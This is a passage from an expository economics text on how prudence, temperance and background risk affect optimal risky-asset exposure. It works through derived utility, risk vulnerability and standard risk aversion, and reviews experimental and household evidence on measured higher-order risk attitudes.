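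Denuit and Eeckhoudt (2016), in *Risk aversion, prudence, and asset allocation*, weakened the test for prudent investors. The weaker test weights each outcome by the portfolio's shortfall, the amount by which it ends below z, and again compares the two assets for every z. It also requires asset 1's mean to be at least as high as asset 2's. The shortfall is the payoff of a put option on the portfolio with strike z, so when the means are equal, asset 1's covariance with every such put must be at least as high as asset 2's.

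In their example, a dollar in asset 1 becomes $1.10 with probability ¾ or $1.30 with probability ¼, and a dollar in asset 2 becomes $1.00 with probability ¼ or $1.20 with probability ¾. The means and variances are equal, but asset 1 is skewed towards gains and asset 2 towards losses. The returns are slightly positively correlated. A portfolio with 40% in asset 1 has four possible values.

| Portfolio value | Probability | Asset 1 minus asset 2 |
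|---|---|---|
| $1.04 | 7/32 | +$0.10 |
| $1.12 | 1/32 | +$0.30 |
| $1.16 | 17/32 | −$0.10 |
| $1.24 | 7/32 | +$0.10 |

Hadar and Seo's test fails at a cut-off of $1.16, where the weighted differences down to that row sum to −$0.022. Some risk-averse investors would therefore put less than 40% in asset 1. For example, an investor who values every dollar equally up to $1.18 and has no use for more would put in only 20%.

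The test for prudent investors gives more weight to the worst outcomes, where asset 1 does better. The portfolio passes this test at every cut-off, so every risk-averse and prudent investor puts at least 40% in asset 1. The test also succeeds at 50%, and a log investor would choose about 53%. If investors are also temperate, the test uses the squared shortfall, which gives the worst outcomes still more weight.

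## How an unavoidable risk changes the exposure

An investor's wages, health costs and house value put her wealth at risk whatever she does with her portfolio. Suppose such a background risk has a mean of zero and is independent of the risky asset's return. Under most common utility functions, she should then hold less of the asset. The usual rule gives the same exposure with or without the background risk, because that risk doesn't change her average wealth or the asset's prospects. Temperance matters more here than in the expansion, where it first appears at order S³, because a background risk changes the leading term.

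### The derived utility function

Call the background risk b and its variance σ_b². Final wealth is now w + b + αx. Since b and x are independent, we can average over b first and define

v(w) = E u(w + b).

The investor then maximizes E v(w + αx), which is the original problem with v in place of u. Economists call v the derived utility function. The small-risk expansion still holds if we compute A, p and t from v.

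For a small background risk, a Taylor expansion gives v' ≈ u' + ½σ_b²u''' and v'' ≈ u'' + ½σ_b²u''''. Since u'''/u' = AP and u''''/u'' = PT, the risk aversion of v is

−v''/v' ≈ A·(1 + ½σ_b²PT)/(1 + ½σ_b²AP) ≈ **A[1 + ½σ_b²P(T − A)]**.

For a prudent and temperate investor, the background risk raises the average value of an extra dollar, which makes the asset's mean return more attractive. It also makes marginal utility steeper, which makes the asset's volatility more harmful. The second effect is larger exactly when T exceeds A, so a prudent investor reduces her exposure if T > A and increases it if T < A.

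Take the CRRA investor with γ = 3 and wealth of 1, and let b be a gain or loss of 20% with equal probability. Her coefficients are A = 3, P = 4 and T = 5, so the formula raises her risk aversion by ½ × 0.04 × 4 × 2 = 16%. The exact calculation is

- v' = ½(0.8⁻³ + 1.2⁻³) = 1.266
- −v'' = 3 × ½(0.8⁻⁴ + 1.2⁻⁴) = 4.385

and the ratio is 3.464, an increase of 15.5%. The exposure under the usual rule falls by about 14% according to the formula and by 13.4% exactly. If the risky asset is the even coin from the introduction, which pays +30% or −20%, solving the full first-order condition lowers her exposure from 0.274 to 0.237. The prudence ratio of v is 1.36 instead of 1.33, so nearly all of the change comes from risk aversion.

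A negative fourth derivative isn't enough for this result. For example, another investor might have marginal utility 1 − 3z + 6z² − 2z³, where z is her wealth minus 1. She is risk averse, prudent and temperate near z = 0. At z = 0 she has the same A = 3 and P = 4 as the CRRA investor, but her T is only 1. The same ±20% risk raises her marginal utility by 24% and its steepness by only 8%. Her risk aversion falls from 3 to 2.61, and she buys about 15% more of the risky asset.

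Some investors don't change their exposure in response to an unavoidable risk. With CARA utility, v(w) = −e^(−aw)·E e^(−ab), which is u multiplied by a positive constant, so an independent background risk of any size and any mean leaves the exposure unchanged. An investor with quadratic utility ignores a zero-mean background risk because her P is zero. An investor with CRRA utility ignores an independent risk that multiplies her whole final wealth, as uncertain inflation might, because the multiplier factors out of her expected utility.

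An unavoidable risk can reduce exposure even if the investor isn't prudent. In *Standard Risk Aversion and the Demand for Risky Assets*, Franke, Stapleton and Subrahmanyam (2000) state the small-risk condition as u'''' < −A·u''', which imprudent investors can also satisfy. It is equivalent to u'''/u' falling with wealth. In their example, u''' and u'''' are both negative and risk aversion rises with wealth, yet a background risk still makes the investor more risk averse.

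### Which background risks matter most

The exact risk aversion of v is an average of A over the outcomes of the background risk, with each outcome weighted by marginal utility:

−v''/v' = E[u'(w + b)·A(w + b)]/E u'(w + b).

For the investor with γ = 3, A is 3.75 after the 20% loss and 2.5 after the gain. The plain average is 3.125, which is 4% above 3 because A is a convex function of wealth. But the loss gets 77% of the weight because money is worth more to her then. This raises the average to 3.464, so most of the increase above 3 comes from the weights.

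The formula for small risks can overstate the effect when γ is high. With γ = 10 and the same ±20% risk, it gives a 44% increase in risk aversion. The true increase is 24%, and it can't exceed 25% because A is only 25% higher after a 20% loss.

The formula also leaves out the shape of the background risk. The table gives exact results for the investor with γ = 3 when the background risk has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20% of wealth, and takes the shape of each of the introduction's four gambles in turn.

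| Shape of the background risk | Rise in risk aversion | Fall in exposure under the usual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Even coin | 15.5% | 13.4% |
| Rare loss | 36.8% | 26.9% |
| Rare gain | 8.6% | 8.0% |
| Long tails | 27.1% | 21.3% |

The rare loss gives her a one-in-five chance of losing 40% of her wealth and a four-in-five chance of gaining 10%. It reduces her exposure twice as much as the even coin does. Someone who might lose her job therefore has more reason to limit her stock holdings than someone whose bonus varies from year to year, even if the two risks have the same variance.

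### Three conditions for risks of any size

The condition T > A at one level of wealth is enough to determine whether a small background risk makes the investor more cautious, but not whether a larger one does. For larger risks, economists have proposed three stronger properties, which differ mainly in which background risks must make the investor more cautious.

John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser proposed proper risk aversion in 1987. It requires that if an investor would reject each of two independent risks on its own, having to bear one never makes her accept the other. Kimball (1993), in *Standard Risk Aversion*, applied the same requirement when the risk she must bear is "loss-aggravating", meaning that it raises expected marginal utility and so makes a small loss of wealth more painful. Gollier and Pratt (1996), in *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, proposed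 a weaker condition. An investor is risk vulnerable if every unfair background risk, one whose mean is zero or negative, makes her more averse to any other independent risk.

In the last column of the table, a sure amount is added to the ±20% background risk of the investor with γ = 3. For each property, the column gives the largest such amount, as a percentage of wealth, at which the property still applies to the risk.

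| Property | Background risks covered | Test at wealth w | Largest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk vulnerability | Unfair | E b ≤ 0 | 0 |
| Proper risk aversion | Undesirable | E u(w + b) ≤ u(w) | 5.6% |
| Standard risk aversion | Loss-aggravating | E u'(w + b) ≥ u'(w) | 7.1% |

Standard risk aversion implies proper risk aversion, which implies risk vulnerability. To prove the second implication, note that a risk-averse investor dislikes an unfair background risk at every level of wealth. If her risk aversion is proper, then at each level of wealth she still rejects every independent risk she would reject without the background risk. By Pratt's theorem, her utility function with the background risk, v, is therefore more risk averse everywhere than her original utility function, u, and she chooses a smaller exposure.

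This argument doesn't carry over directly to the other two properties, because whether a background risk qualifies under them depends on the investor's wealth. Gollier and Kimball (2018) show in *Toward a Systematic Approach to the Economic Effects of Risk* that, at a single level of wealth, rejecting more gambles doesn't necessarily mean choosing a smaller stake in each. However, Kimball proved that every loss-aggravating risk reduces the optimal investment in any independent asset if and only if the investor has standard risk aversion, as Jargalsaikhan (2010) recounts in *The measure of risk aversion*.

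These conditions guarantee caution for classes of risks, but a particular investor may also be cautious when facing risks outside those classes. The investor in the table remains more risk averse with the background risk than without it until the risk's mean reaches about 12% of wealth.

### Why falling A and falling P are enough

Standard risk aversion is the easiest of the three properties to check, because it holds exactly when A and P both fall with wealth, which means that T ≥ P ≥ A at every level of wealth. CRRA utility satisfies this condition.

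A short proof that a loss-aggravating background risk then raises risk aversion uses precautionary premiums. Define ψ₁ and ψ₂ by

E u'(w + b) = u'(w − ψ₁) and E u''(w + b) = u''(w − ψ₂).

Here ψ₁ is the usual precautionary premium, and ψ₂ is the sure loss that would change u'' as much as the background risk does. Because b is loss-aggravating, ψ₁ is at least zero. Because T ≥ P, Pratt's theorem makes ψ₂ at least as large as ψ₁. The size of u'' falls with wealth for a prudent investor, so

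−v''(w)/v'(w) = −u''(w − ψ₂)/u'(w − ψ₁) ≥ −u''(w − ψ₁)/u'(w − ψ₁) = A(w − ψ₁) ≥ A(w).

The first inequality requires falling prudence and the last requires falling risk aversion. In the example with γ = 3 and a ±20% risk, ψ₁ is 7.6% of wealth and ψ₂ is 9.1%. A sure loss of 7.6% would raise her risk aversion from 3 to 3.25, and the gap between the two premiums accounts for the rest of the rise to 3.46.

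Kimball's own proof shows that the two risks make each other worse. Let y be a second risk, independent of b, that the investor would reject on its own. The logarithm of −u'' has slope −P, so it is convex when P falls with wealth. Integrating the resulting inequality twice gives, for any two changes in wealth b and y,

u(w + b + y) − u(w + b) − u(w + y) + u(w) ≤ [u'(w + b) − u'(w)]·[u'(w + y) − u'(w)]/u''(w).

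Now average over both risks. Independence lets us average each bracket separately. The first average is at least zero because b is loss-aggravating. So is the second, because when A falls with wealth every undesirable risk is also loss-aggravating. Since u'' is negative, the right side is at most zero, and rearranging the left gives

E u(w + b + y) − E u(w + b) ≤ E u(w + y) − u(w) ≤ 0.

So y does at least as much harm when the investor already bears b, and she still rejects it. With CARA utility, the inequality before averaging is an equality.

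Both conditions are also necessary. A sure loss is loss-aggravating, so an investor with standard risk aversion who rejects a gamble must still reject it after becoming poorer. This requires A to fall as wealth rises. A sure loss is also undesirable, so substituting it for y shows similarly that P must fall as wealth rises.

### The weaker conditions

For risk vulnerability, we need only that the weighted average of A never drops below A(w) when b has a mean of zero or less. Equivalently, the function

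h(x) = u'(w + x)·[A(w + x) − A(w)]

must have an average of at least zero for every such b. Gollier and Kimball prove that it is enough to check risks with two outcomes, which leads to a condition on single changes in wealth: h(x) ≥ x·u'(w)·A'(w) for every x. In other words, h must lie on or above its tangent at zero. Unfair risks with negative means also require A to be nonincreasing.

For very small x, this requires A'' ≥ 2AA', which for a prudent investor is again the condition T ≥ A. Risk vulnerability therefore requires both P ≥ A and T ≥ A at every level of wealth, but these inequalities don't guarantee it for large risks. A sufficient condition is that A is falling and convex. A loss then raises A by at least as much as its slope implies, and the extra weight on that loss magnifies the increase, while the reduced weight on a gain limits the fall in A. For investors whose risk aversion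 falls with wealth, Gollier and Pratt give the sufficient condition A'' ≥ AA', which is less demanding than convexity.

Pratt and Zeckhauser found that mixtures of CARA functions with positive weights are proper. This large family includes log utility and the risk-averse power functions. A background risk with a mean of zero multiplies the weight of each component by E e^(−ab), which is larger for components with a higher a, so the more risk-averse components gain relative weight. For instance, the function −e^(−W) − ⅓e^(−3W) has A = 2 at W = 0. A background risk of ±0.2 multiplies the first component by 1.02 and the second by 1.19, which raises A to 2.075, even though each component's own risk aversion stays the same.

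A utility function whose derivatives alternate in sign isn't necessarily proper. Jargalsaikhan reproduces a family of counterexamples, including u(W) = e^W − e^(−2W), where W is wealth measured from a reference level. When W is below zero, the first derivative is positive, the signs alternate from there, and risk aversion falls with wealth. Yet two independent gambles that each leave the investor indifferent can be attractive when she takes both, which properness rules out.

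### When a background risk gets worse

A background risk with a negative mean combines a sure loss with a zero-mean risk. If the average loss is k, the small-risk formula becomes

A[1 + k(P − A) + ½σ_b²P(T − A)].

If the investor with γ = 3 has an even chance of losing 20% of her wealth or nothing, her risk aversion rises by 16.5%. The average loss of 10% alone would raise it by 11%, and uncertainty about the loss accounts for the rest. An investor with quadratic utility, by contrast, is less risk-averse when she is poorer, so an unfair background risk makes her buy more of the risky asset.

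*Changes in Background Risk and Risk Taking Behavior*, by Eeckhoudt, Gollier and Schlesinger, studies how people react when a background risk they already bear gets worse. It covers first-order deteriorations, which move probability to worse outcomes, and second-order deteriorations, which also include mean-preserving spreads. Preferences that guarantee caution when a background risk first appears don't guarantee it when an existing one worsens.

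If the investor with γ = 3 and safe wealth of 1 faces a gain or loss of 50%, her derived risk aversion is 5.86. Shrinking the possible gain to 20% makes her worse off, but it lowers her risk aversion to 5.76 and raises her exposure under the usual rule by 1.6%. The good outcome's weight in the average of A rises from less than 4% to almost 7%, because she has less money in that outcome and an extra dollar is worth more to her. Her A there rises from 2 to 2.5, but that is still far below her A of 6 in the bad outcome, so the extra weight lowers the average.

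More generally, a small loss in the outcome with wealth z raises derived risk aversion only if P(z) is at least as large as the current derived risk aversion. Derived risk aversion can be as high as A at the poorest outcome, so ruling out exceptions requires the lowest P over the range of wealth to be at least as large as the highest A. For γ = 3, this condition fails once the richest outcome exceeds the poorest by more than a third. For a small mean-preserving spread, T replaces P, and with γ = 3 the richest outcome can exceed the poorest by up to two thirds.

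Franke and colleagues call the conditions that Eeckhoudt, Gollier and Schlesinger found "very restrictive". They obtain a milder condition by considering only what they call simple increases in risk, in which outcomes below some point get worse and those above it get better while the mean stays the same. Doubling every outcome of a zero-mean risk is an example. For these increases, standard risk aversion is enough to make derived risk aversion rise. They also show that when an investor can buy separate claims on each state of the market, her purchases become less sensitive to prices everywhere only if she has standard risk aversion, not just risk vulnerability.

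Crainich, Eeckhoudt and Le Courtois (2014), in *Decreasing downside risk aversion and background risk*, find that the ratio u'''/u' must fall with wealth if every zero-mean background risk is to raise risk aversion. A stricter version of this condition, in the sense of Stephen Ross, is sufficient.

### Risks that move with the market

So far the background risk has been independent of the risky asset. If wages tend to fall when stocks do, an investor already has some exposure to the stock market through her job. To leading order, her first-order condition gives

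α ≈ m/(Aσ²) − cov(b, x)/σ².

The second term offsets the part of the background risk that moves with the asset. It depends only on the covariance, not on prudence or temperance, and can easily be larger than the effect of an independent risk.

For an asset with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 25%, the usual rule gives the investor with γ = 3 an exposure of 0.267. If her background risk has a standard deviation of 20% of wealth and a correlation of 0.2 with the asset, the second term subtracts 0.16. A correlation of only 0.05 subtracts 0.04, about as much as an independent background risk with the same standard deviation would. A correlation of −0.05 would cancel the effect of the independent risk.

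A background risk can strongly affect the exposure even when it is uncorrelated with the asset's return. Suppose the asset is the even coin and the background risk appears only when the asset falls. The risk is ±28% in that case, so its overall standard deviation is still 20%, and its correlation with the return is zero. A prudent investor values money more when her income is uncertain, so this asset loses money exactly when she values money most. She therefore sells about 0.04 short, whereas she would hold 0.237 if the background risk were independent.

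The earlier definitions don't extend easily to dependent risks. Jargalsaikhan gives an example in which an investor faces extra noise only when she is rich. This can make her less risk averse even if her preferences are proper, because her outcomes in the rich state then carry more weight.

### Do people with riskier incomes hold fewer stocks?

Luigi Guiso, Tullio Jappelli and Daniele Terlizzese used a 1989 Bank of Italy survey that asked households about the range of earnings they expected. In a 1996 article, they found that households with more uncertain earnings held a smaller share of their wealth in risky assets, though the effect was small.

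Comparing households in this way can understate the effect of income risk, because people who don't mind risk may choose both unstable jobs and risky portfolios. Sébastien Betermier and colleagues reduced this problem by following Swedish households that changed industry between 1999 and 2002. In 2012 they reported that moving from an industry with very stable wages to one with very volatile wages lowered the risky share by up to 35%. Following the same households over time removes fixed differences between them, but a household may change jobs because its attitude to risk has changed.

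To study a risk that workers couldn't choose or avoid, Andreas Fagereng, Luigi Guiso and Luigi Pistaferri matched Norwegian workers with their employers and used the part of each firm's changes in profitability that reached its workers' wages. In their 2018 article, they found a much larger effect on portfolios per unit of wage risk than estimates that treat all variation in earnings as unavoidable. The total effect was still modest because firms shield their workers from most of these changes.

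The formula implies a modest total effect when background risk is small. For a CRRA investor, risk aversion rises proportionally by about (γ + 1) times the variance of the background risk relative to wealth. If γ is 3 and wealth includes the value of future wages, the increase is 1% when the standard deviation is 5% of wealth and 4% when it is 10%.

*A test of risk vulnerability in the wider population*, by Bacon, Conte and Moffatt, uses people's stated attitudes to risk in a German household panel and finds that absolute risk aversion rises with background risk. This supports the mechanism more directly than stockholding data do, because a correlation between wages and share prices can change a person's portfolio without changing her attitude to risk. But it doesn't measure how much background risk would reduce her stockholding.

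## What experiments and household data show

The expansion uses three numbers about the investor at her safe wealth: risk aversion A, the prudence ratio p and the temperance ratio t. Economists have tried to measure prudence and temperance directly, mostly by paying people for their choices between small lotteries. They find that most people are prudent, but the evidence for temperance is weaker. None of the studies below gives values of p and t that we could use in the formula with much confidence.

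### Three ways to measure the attitudes

The simplest method is to offer people the lottery pairs that define prudence and temperance and count their choices. This shows the sign of u''' or u'''', but not its size. An expected-utility maximizer with a positive u''' should choose the prudent lottery every time, whether her P is large or tiny. If she chooses it in four pairs out of six, either she made mistakes or her u''' changes sign with wealth, and we can't tell which from the count.

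Another method is to ask for a price. In a 2014 article, Sebastian Ebert and Daniel Wiesen measured how much extra money people wanted before they would take the imprudent or intemperate lottery. Under expected utility, this premium depends on the derivatives in a simple way when the risks are small. Suppose the prudence pair has a sure loss k and a risk with variance V. The two expected utilities then differ by about ¼kV·u''', so the person needs a sure payment of about

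¼kV·u'''/u'

on top of the imprudent lottery. For a temperance pair with variances V₁ and V₂, the payment is about ⅛V₁V₂·(−u''''/u'). With log utility and the earlier examples, the formulas give 12 cents and 3 cents, close to the exact values of 13 and 3.

A premium therefore measures AP or APT, not P or T alone. Dividing AP by A² gives p, but it magnifies any error in A. If the estimate of A is 20% too high, p will be about 31% too low.

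Ebert and Wiesen found a larger premium for prudence than for temperance. According to Lau and Yoo (2022, *Structural Estimation of Higher Order Risk Attitudes*), Ebert and Wiesen also showed that prospect theory can reproduce this feature of their data, while the common utility functions can't. However, which premium is larger depends on the stakes, and the log investor above also requires a larger premium for prudence.

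The third method estimates a person's utility curve and differentiates it. In principle this gives all three coefficients, but each further derivative is more sensitive to errors in the curve.

Whichever method they use, researchers can afford to pay only small amounts, so they learn about utility over tens or hundreds of euros. But the expansion uses the derivatives of utility at the investor's whole safe wealth.

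### What people choose between lotteries

Deck and Schlesinger (2009), in *Exploring Higher-Order Risk Effects*, gave 99 business students in Alabama and Arkansas six choices that tested prudence and four that tested temperance. In one temperance task, a student had $55 and faced two gambles, one of ±$5 and one of ±$45. She chose whether to put both gambles in one of two states or one in each, and a coin toss then picked the state. The students played for real money, and the best outcome in this task was $105.

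The students were mostly prudent but, by a modest margin, intemperate. A risk-averse person with CARA or CRRA utility cannot be both prudent and intemperate. Raising the stakes fivefold made the students less intemperate, and there was weak evidence that it made them more prudent.

Deck and Schlesinger ran a larger experiment with 38 lottery pairs and found temperance more common than intemperance. They suggested that the first sample might have contained unusually many risk lovers, who tend to be intemperate if they like to combine good with good. They couldn't check this because the first experiment didn't measure risk aversion.

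*Exploring the consistency of higher-order risk preferences* (Haering, Heinrich and Mayrhofer) used the same 38 pairs with 605 students in China, the United States and Germany. In each country, at least 80% of the students were risk averse, and the risk-averse students were on average prudent and temperate. The risk lovers were also prudent in all three countries. They leaned towards intemperance in China and the United States, but not clearly in Germany.

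The researchers then looked for students whose choices fitted one of the two patterns too closely to be guesses. By their strictest test, 42–45% of the students in each country consistently combined good with bad, and 6–9% combined good with good. By the loosest test, these shares rose to 60–64% and 11–15%, and about a quarter still fitted neither pattern.

Multiplying the payoffs by ten for 48 of the Chinese students made them slightly more risk averse and had no detectable effect on prudence or temperance. The presentation of the lotteries had a larger effect. Haering and colleagues showed 143 German students the same lotteries in two forms, once as a gamble inside a gamble and once as a plain list of outcomes and probabilities. The students chose the prudent and temperate options more often in the first form, although an expected-utility maximizer would treat the two forms alike.

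Students may not be typical investors. In *Higher Order Risk Attitudes, Demographics, and Financial Decisions* (2011), an early version of a 2014 article, Noussair, Trautmann and van de Kuilen tested 109 students and 3,457 members of a Dutch internet panel that represents the adult population. In both groups, most choices were prudent and most were temperate, but prudence was more common. The students and the better-educated panel members were more prudent than the other panel members, and women were more risk averse and more temperate than men.

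### Utility curves for 658 young people

The most detailed measurements come from an article by Schneider and Sutter, published in January 2026. In autumn 2018 they ran an experiment with 658 pupils aged 10 to 21 in four German schools. The pupils made 18 choices between a sure amount and a 50-50 lottery, in an experimental currency called taler. A pupil could earn at most 120% of the weekly pocket money that a German ministry recommended for their age.

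The pupil first chose between a lottery paying 0 or 140 taler and a sure 70 taler. If she took the sure amount, the next one offered was lower, and if she took the lottery, it was higher. After three choices, the researchers took the midpoint of the remaining interval as her certainty equivalent. Suppose this is 59. If utility is 0 at 0 taler and 1 at 140, her utility at 59 is ½. The next lottery pays 0 or 59, and its certainty equivalent has a utility of ¼. The third pays 59 or 140, and its certainty equivalent has a utility of ¾.

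If the last two answers are 25 and 93, her utility rises by ¼ over each of four successive intervals of 25, 34, 34 and 47 taler. On average, each taler adds less utility than the one before, so she is risk averse. Her marginal utility also falls faster near the bottom of the range than near the top, which is a sign of prudence.

Three further certainty equivalents fill the widest gaps. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve through the eight points, penalizing wiggles. They chose the size of each pupil's penalty by repeatedly leaving out two points and checking how well the curve predicted them. A pupil with erratic answers therefore gets a smoother curve, so noise alone is less likely to make her look very prudent or imprudent.

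The study measured risk aversion, prudence and temperance by −u''/u', u'''/u' and −u''''/u', averaging each derivative over the whole range from 0 to 140 taler before dividing. The average of a derivative over a range equals the change in the next lower derivative from one end to the other, divided by the length of the range. The prudence measure therefore compares the curvature of utility at 0 taler with its curvature at 140 and ignores its curvature in between, although a fitted curve is usually least reliable at its ends.

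By these measures, 70% of the pupils were risk averse, 67% were prudent and 57% were temperate. Girls scored higher than boys on all three, and age made no difference. Pupils who made more prudent choices in three ordinary lottery pairs also scored higher on the prudence measure.

As a check, Schneider and Sutter built a simpler prudence measure from three certainty equivalents, and 88% of the pupils were prudent by this measure. It adds the square of the pupil's average risk premium, as a fraction of the lottery's range, to the rate at which this premium falls with wealth. When amounts are in taler, the square is usually much larger than the rate, and it can't be negative, which may explain why the percentage is so high.

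Lau and Yoo criticized an earlier version of the method because an early mistake affects every later lottery and a strategic pupil could reject good sure amounts to get better offers later. They also objected that all the lotteries have zero skewness and the lowest possible kurtosis, so the choices can't reveal how people feel about either. Schneider and Sutter found no sign that pupils answered strategically. They answer the objection about skewness and kurtosis by arguing that prudence can be inferred from how the answers change with the amounts at stake. That is correct under expected utility, but it means their measure depends on that theory more than the lottery pairs do.

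### Do measured attitudes fit the CRRA pattern?

Under CRRA utility, relative prudence is γ + 1 and relative temperance is γ + 2, so every risk-averse person must be prudent and temperate. Among the German pupils, 70% were risk averse but only 57% were temperate, so at least 13% were risk averse without being temperate. CRRA also implies that all three measures rank risk-averse people in the same order. Measured risk aversion had a high correlation with temperance (0.87) but a lower one with prudence (0.56). Measurement error would produce some of these departures even if everyone had CRRA utility.

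Lau and Yoo allowed for such errors explicitly. They had 123 participants at Copenhagen Business School each make 200 choices between lotteries that paid 100 to 700 kroner (about $15 to $103). The probabilities varied, but the prizes stayed the same. Instead of assuming a formula for utility, they let it take a separate value at each of the seven prizes. They also fitted CRRA utility for comparison, and the average γ was 0.99, which is almost exactly log utility. The table compares their average utility curve with a log curve over the same range.

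| Income step (kroner) | Estimated gain in utility | Gain with log utility |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 0.322 | 0.356 |
| 200 to 300 | 0.181 | 0.208 |
| 300 to 400 | 0.159 | 0.148 |
| 400 to 500 | 0.137 | 0.115 |
| 500 to 600 | 0.111 | 0.094 |
| 600 to 700 | 0.090 | 0.079 |

The two curves look alike but have different third derivatives. After the second step, the estimated gains fall by about 0.02 per step, so marginal utility is close to a straight line, as it is under quadratic utility. Nearly all the prudence in the average curve comes from the large drop in gains between the first and second steps. Under log utility, the drops keep shrinking with every step.

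Results for individuals are just as uneven. Only 1.5% of participants were prudent at every income level, and 6% were temperate at every level. On average, people were temperate at low incomes and intemperate at high ones. Such variation with income could explain why the same person often chooses differently in lottery pairs with different prizes. Counting a person's prudent choices would make these differences look like weak prudence or error.

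One can still get a rough value for the ratios in the expansion from the averages that Lau and Yoo report. Averaged over income levels, their flexible curves have −u''/u' = 0.289, u'''/u' = 0.198 and −u''''/u' = 0.125 (with income in hundreds of kroner). Then

p ≈ 0.198/0.289² ≈ 2.4 and t ≈ 0.125/(0.289 × 0.198) ≈ 2.2.

The same calculation for their CRRA curves gives 2.0 and 2.9, close to the exact log values of 2 and 3, so the calculation is fairly accurate. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.2 and a skewness of −1, a p of 2.4 would make the second-order cut in exposure 24% instead of 20%. CRRA is therefore a tolerable guide to the average p in this sample, even though it describes few individuals well.

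Most other estimates of the size of prudence depend on an assumed formula for utility. Noussair and colleagues estimated a relative risk aversion of 0.89 to 1.43 for a representative Dutch adult and a relative prudence of 1.68 to 2.24. These look like the CRRA pattern, but Lau and Yoo point out that the prudence choices show only whether prudence is positive or negative. The estimate of its size therefore comes mostly from the risk-aversion choices and the assumed formula. Noussair and colleagues also cite estimates from household saving and consumption, which range from roughly zero to more than five. Prudent people may choose safe jobs, which gives them less reason to save and makes them look less prudent than they are.

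If people have CRRA utility over the payoffs, multiplying every payoff by the same number shouldn't change any choice. When Noussair and colleagues raised hypothetical payoffs from an average of €70 to €10,500, people made more risk-averse and more temperate choices, while prudence stayed about the same.

### Do they predict how much people invest?

With A held constant, prudent people should invest more or less depending on the asset's skewness. More temperate people should hold less of any asset with a positive mean.

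The Dutch data fit this fairly well. Noussair and colleagues matched people's lottery choices with their reported finances. Temperate people had less risky portfolios. Prudent people had more wealth, were more likely to have a savings account and were less likely to have credit card debt. Surprisingly, risk aversion wasn't related to any of these.

That last result is a reason for caution about the others. By the usual rule, exposure depends mainly on risk aversion, and temperance is a correction. If measured risk aversion is unrelated to people's portfolios, it is probably a poor measure of the A that governs them. Controlling for it then doesn't hold A constant, and the temperance choices may partly reflect ordinary risk aversion that the other choices missed.

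Schneider and Sutter asked their pupils about many kinds of behaviour and related the answers to all three attitudes at once. They controlled for age, sex, cognitive ability, impatience, pocket money and other characteristics. Each number below is the change in the behaviour, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the attitude. Standard errors are in brackets.

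| Behaviour | Risk aversion | Prudence | Temperance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone addiction | −0.023 (0.086) | −0.160 (0.025) | 0.017 (0.045) |
| Saving | 0.096 (0.105) | 0.058 (0.034) | 0.087 (0.035) |
| Risky investment | −0.066 (0.070) | −0.045 (0.043) | −0.032 (0.016) |
| Insurance | −0.018 (0.044) | −0.023 (0.024) | −0.001 (0.046) |
| Preventing harm the same day | 0.120 (0.063) | −0.119 (0.033) | 0.017 (0.039) |
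| Preventing harm later on | 0.167 (0.060) | 0.010 (0.042) | 0.078 (0.034) |
| Cautious planning | −0.063 (0.050) | 0.028 (0.051) | 0.170 (0.045) |

Prudence is most clearly related to health. Prudent pupils reported less compulsive phone use, and the result was nearly the same for an index that also included smoking and drinking. They also made less effort to prevent harm on the same day, for example by packing food for a journey. This agrees with Eeckhoudt and Gollier's theoretical result that a prudent person would rather keep resources to face a risk than spend them on making it less likely. Temperate pupils planned more cautiously, for example by leaving more time for a trip when delays were uncertain.

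The effect of temperance on investment has the expected sign and is barely statistically significant, but it is tiny. A difference of one standard deviation in temperance goes with a difference of about 3% of a standard deviation in investing, and temperance explains about 0.1% of the variance between pupils. Prudence has no clear effect on investment.

The behaviour data are also an imperfect measure of risk exposure. Pupils reported their own behaviour, and one of the investment questions asked whether they had ever taken money meant for something else, such as a holiday or a present, and used it for a bet or put it into stocks. The skewness of a bet may be very different from that of a share index, so prudence could make pupils more likely to do one and less likely to do the other.

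The phrase "holding risk aversion constant" is also problematic in this table. Because the three attitudes are strongly correlated, Schneider and Sutter adjusted two of them in each regression, removing whatever they shared with the third. The unadjusted attitude was the one that theory singles out for the behaviour in question. For risky investment, that attitude is temperance, so its coefficient includes whatever it shares with risk aversion. They report very similar results when they enter all three measures unadjusted, which does hold the others constant, but warn that these estimates are imprecise.

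Pupils who described themselves in a survey as more willing to take risks invested more, with a coefficient of 0.135, four times the size of the one for temperance. Economists usually treat these answers as a measure of risk aversion, and the German study of background risk in the last section relied on such answers. Schneider and Sutter find that they also reflect prudence and, to a lesser degree, temperance. Once they control for both, the answers no longer predict unhealthy behaviour.

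### Could other theories explain the same choices?

Choices between the lottery pairs reveal u''' and u'''' only if people maximize expected utility. John Quiggin's 1982 alternative, rank-dependent utility, keeps a utility curve but lets people distort probabilities. Let ω(q) be the weight a person gives to a probability q of doing at least as well as some outcome. Yaari's dual theory is the special case in which utility is a straight line.

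Take the prudence pair with $100, a loss of $20 and a risk of ±$10. The prudent lottery pays $80 half the time and $90 or $110 a quarter of the time each. A dual-theory chooser is sure of $80, gets at least $10 more with probability ½ and a further $20 with probability ¼, so she values it at

80 + 10ω(½) + 20ω(¼).

The other lottery is worth 70 + 20ω(¾) + 10ω(½) to her. She therefore makes the prudent choice if ω(¾) − ω(¼) is less than ½, which happens when she is not very sensitive to differences between intermediate probabilities.

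The weighting function that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992 has this property, with ω(¼) = 0.291 and ω(¾) = 0.568. A person with these weights and straight-line utility values the prudent lottery about $4.45 more than the other. For the log investor, who doesn't distort probabilities, the difference was 13 cents. Even when u''' is zero, weighting can thus produce a far stronger preference for the prudent lottery than a typical utility curve does.

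The certainty-equivalent method has the same weakness. The pupil who answered 59, 25 and 93 seemed risk averse and prudent, but a pupil with straight-line utility who gives the better outcome of every 50-50 lottery a weight of 0.42 would give the same answers after rounding. Schneider and Sutter used only 50-50 lotteries partly to limit this problem, since only one weight can matter in them. They also report that their main results hold in checks for probability weighting and reference points. These checks support the link between their measures and behaviour, though a measure can predict behaviour well without being a derivative of utility.

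Lau and Yoo tried to separate the two influences by estimating weights and utility together. They then predicted what share of people would make the prudent and temperate choices in a standard pair if only one influence were at work.

| Influences at work | Prudent | Temperate |
|---|---|---|
| Utility and weighting | 48% | 64% |
| Utility only | 41% | 69% |
| Weighting only | 63% | 49% |

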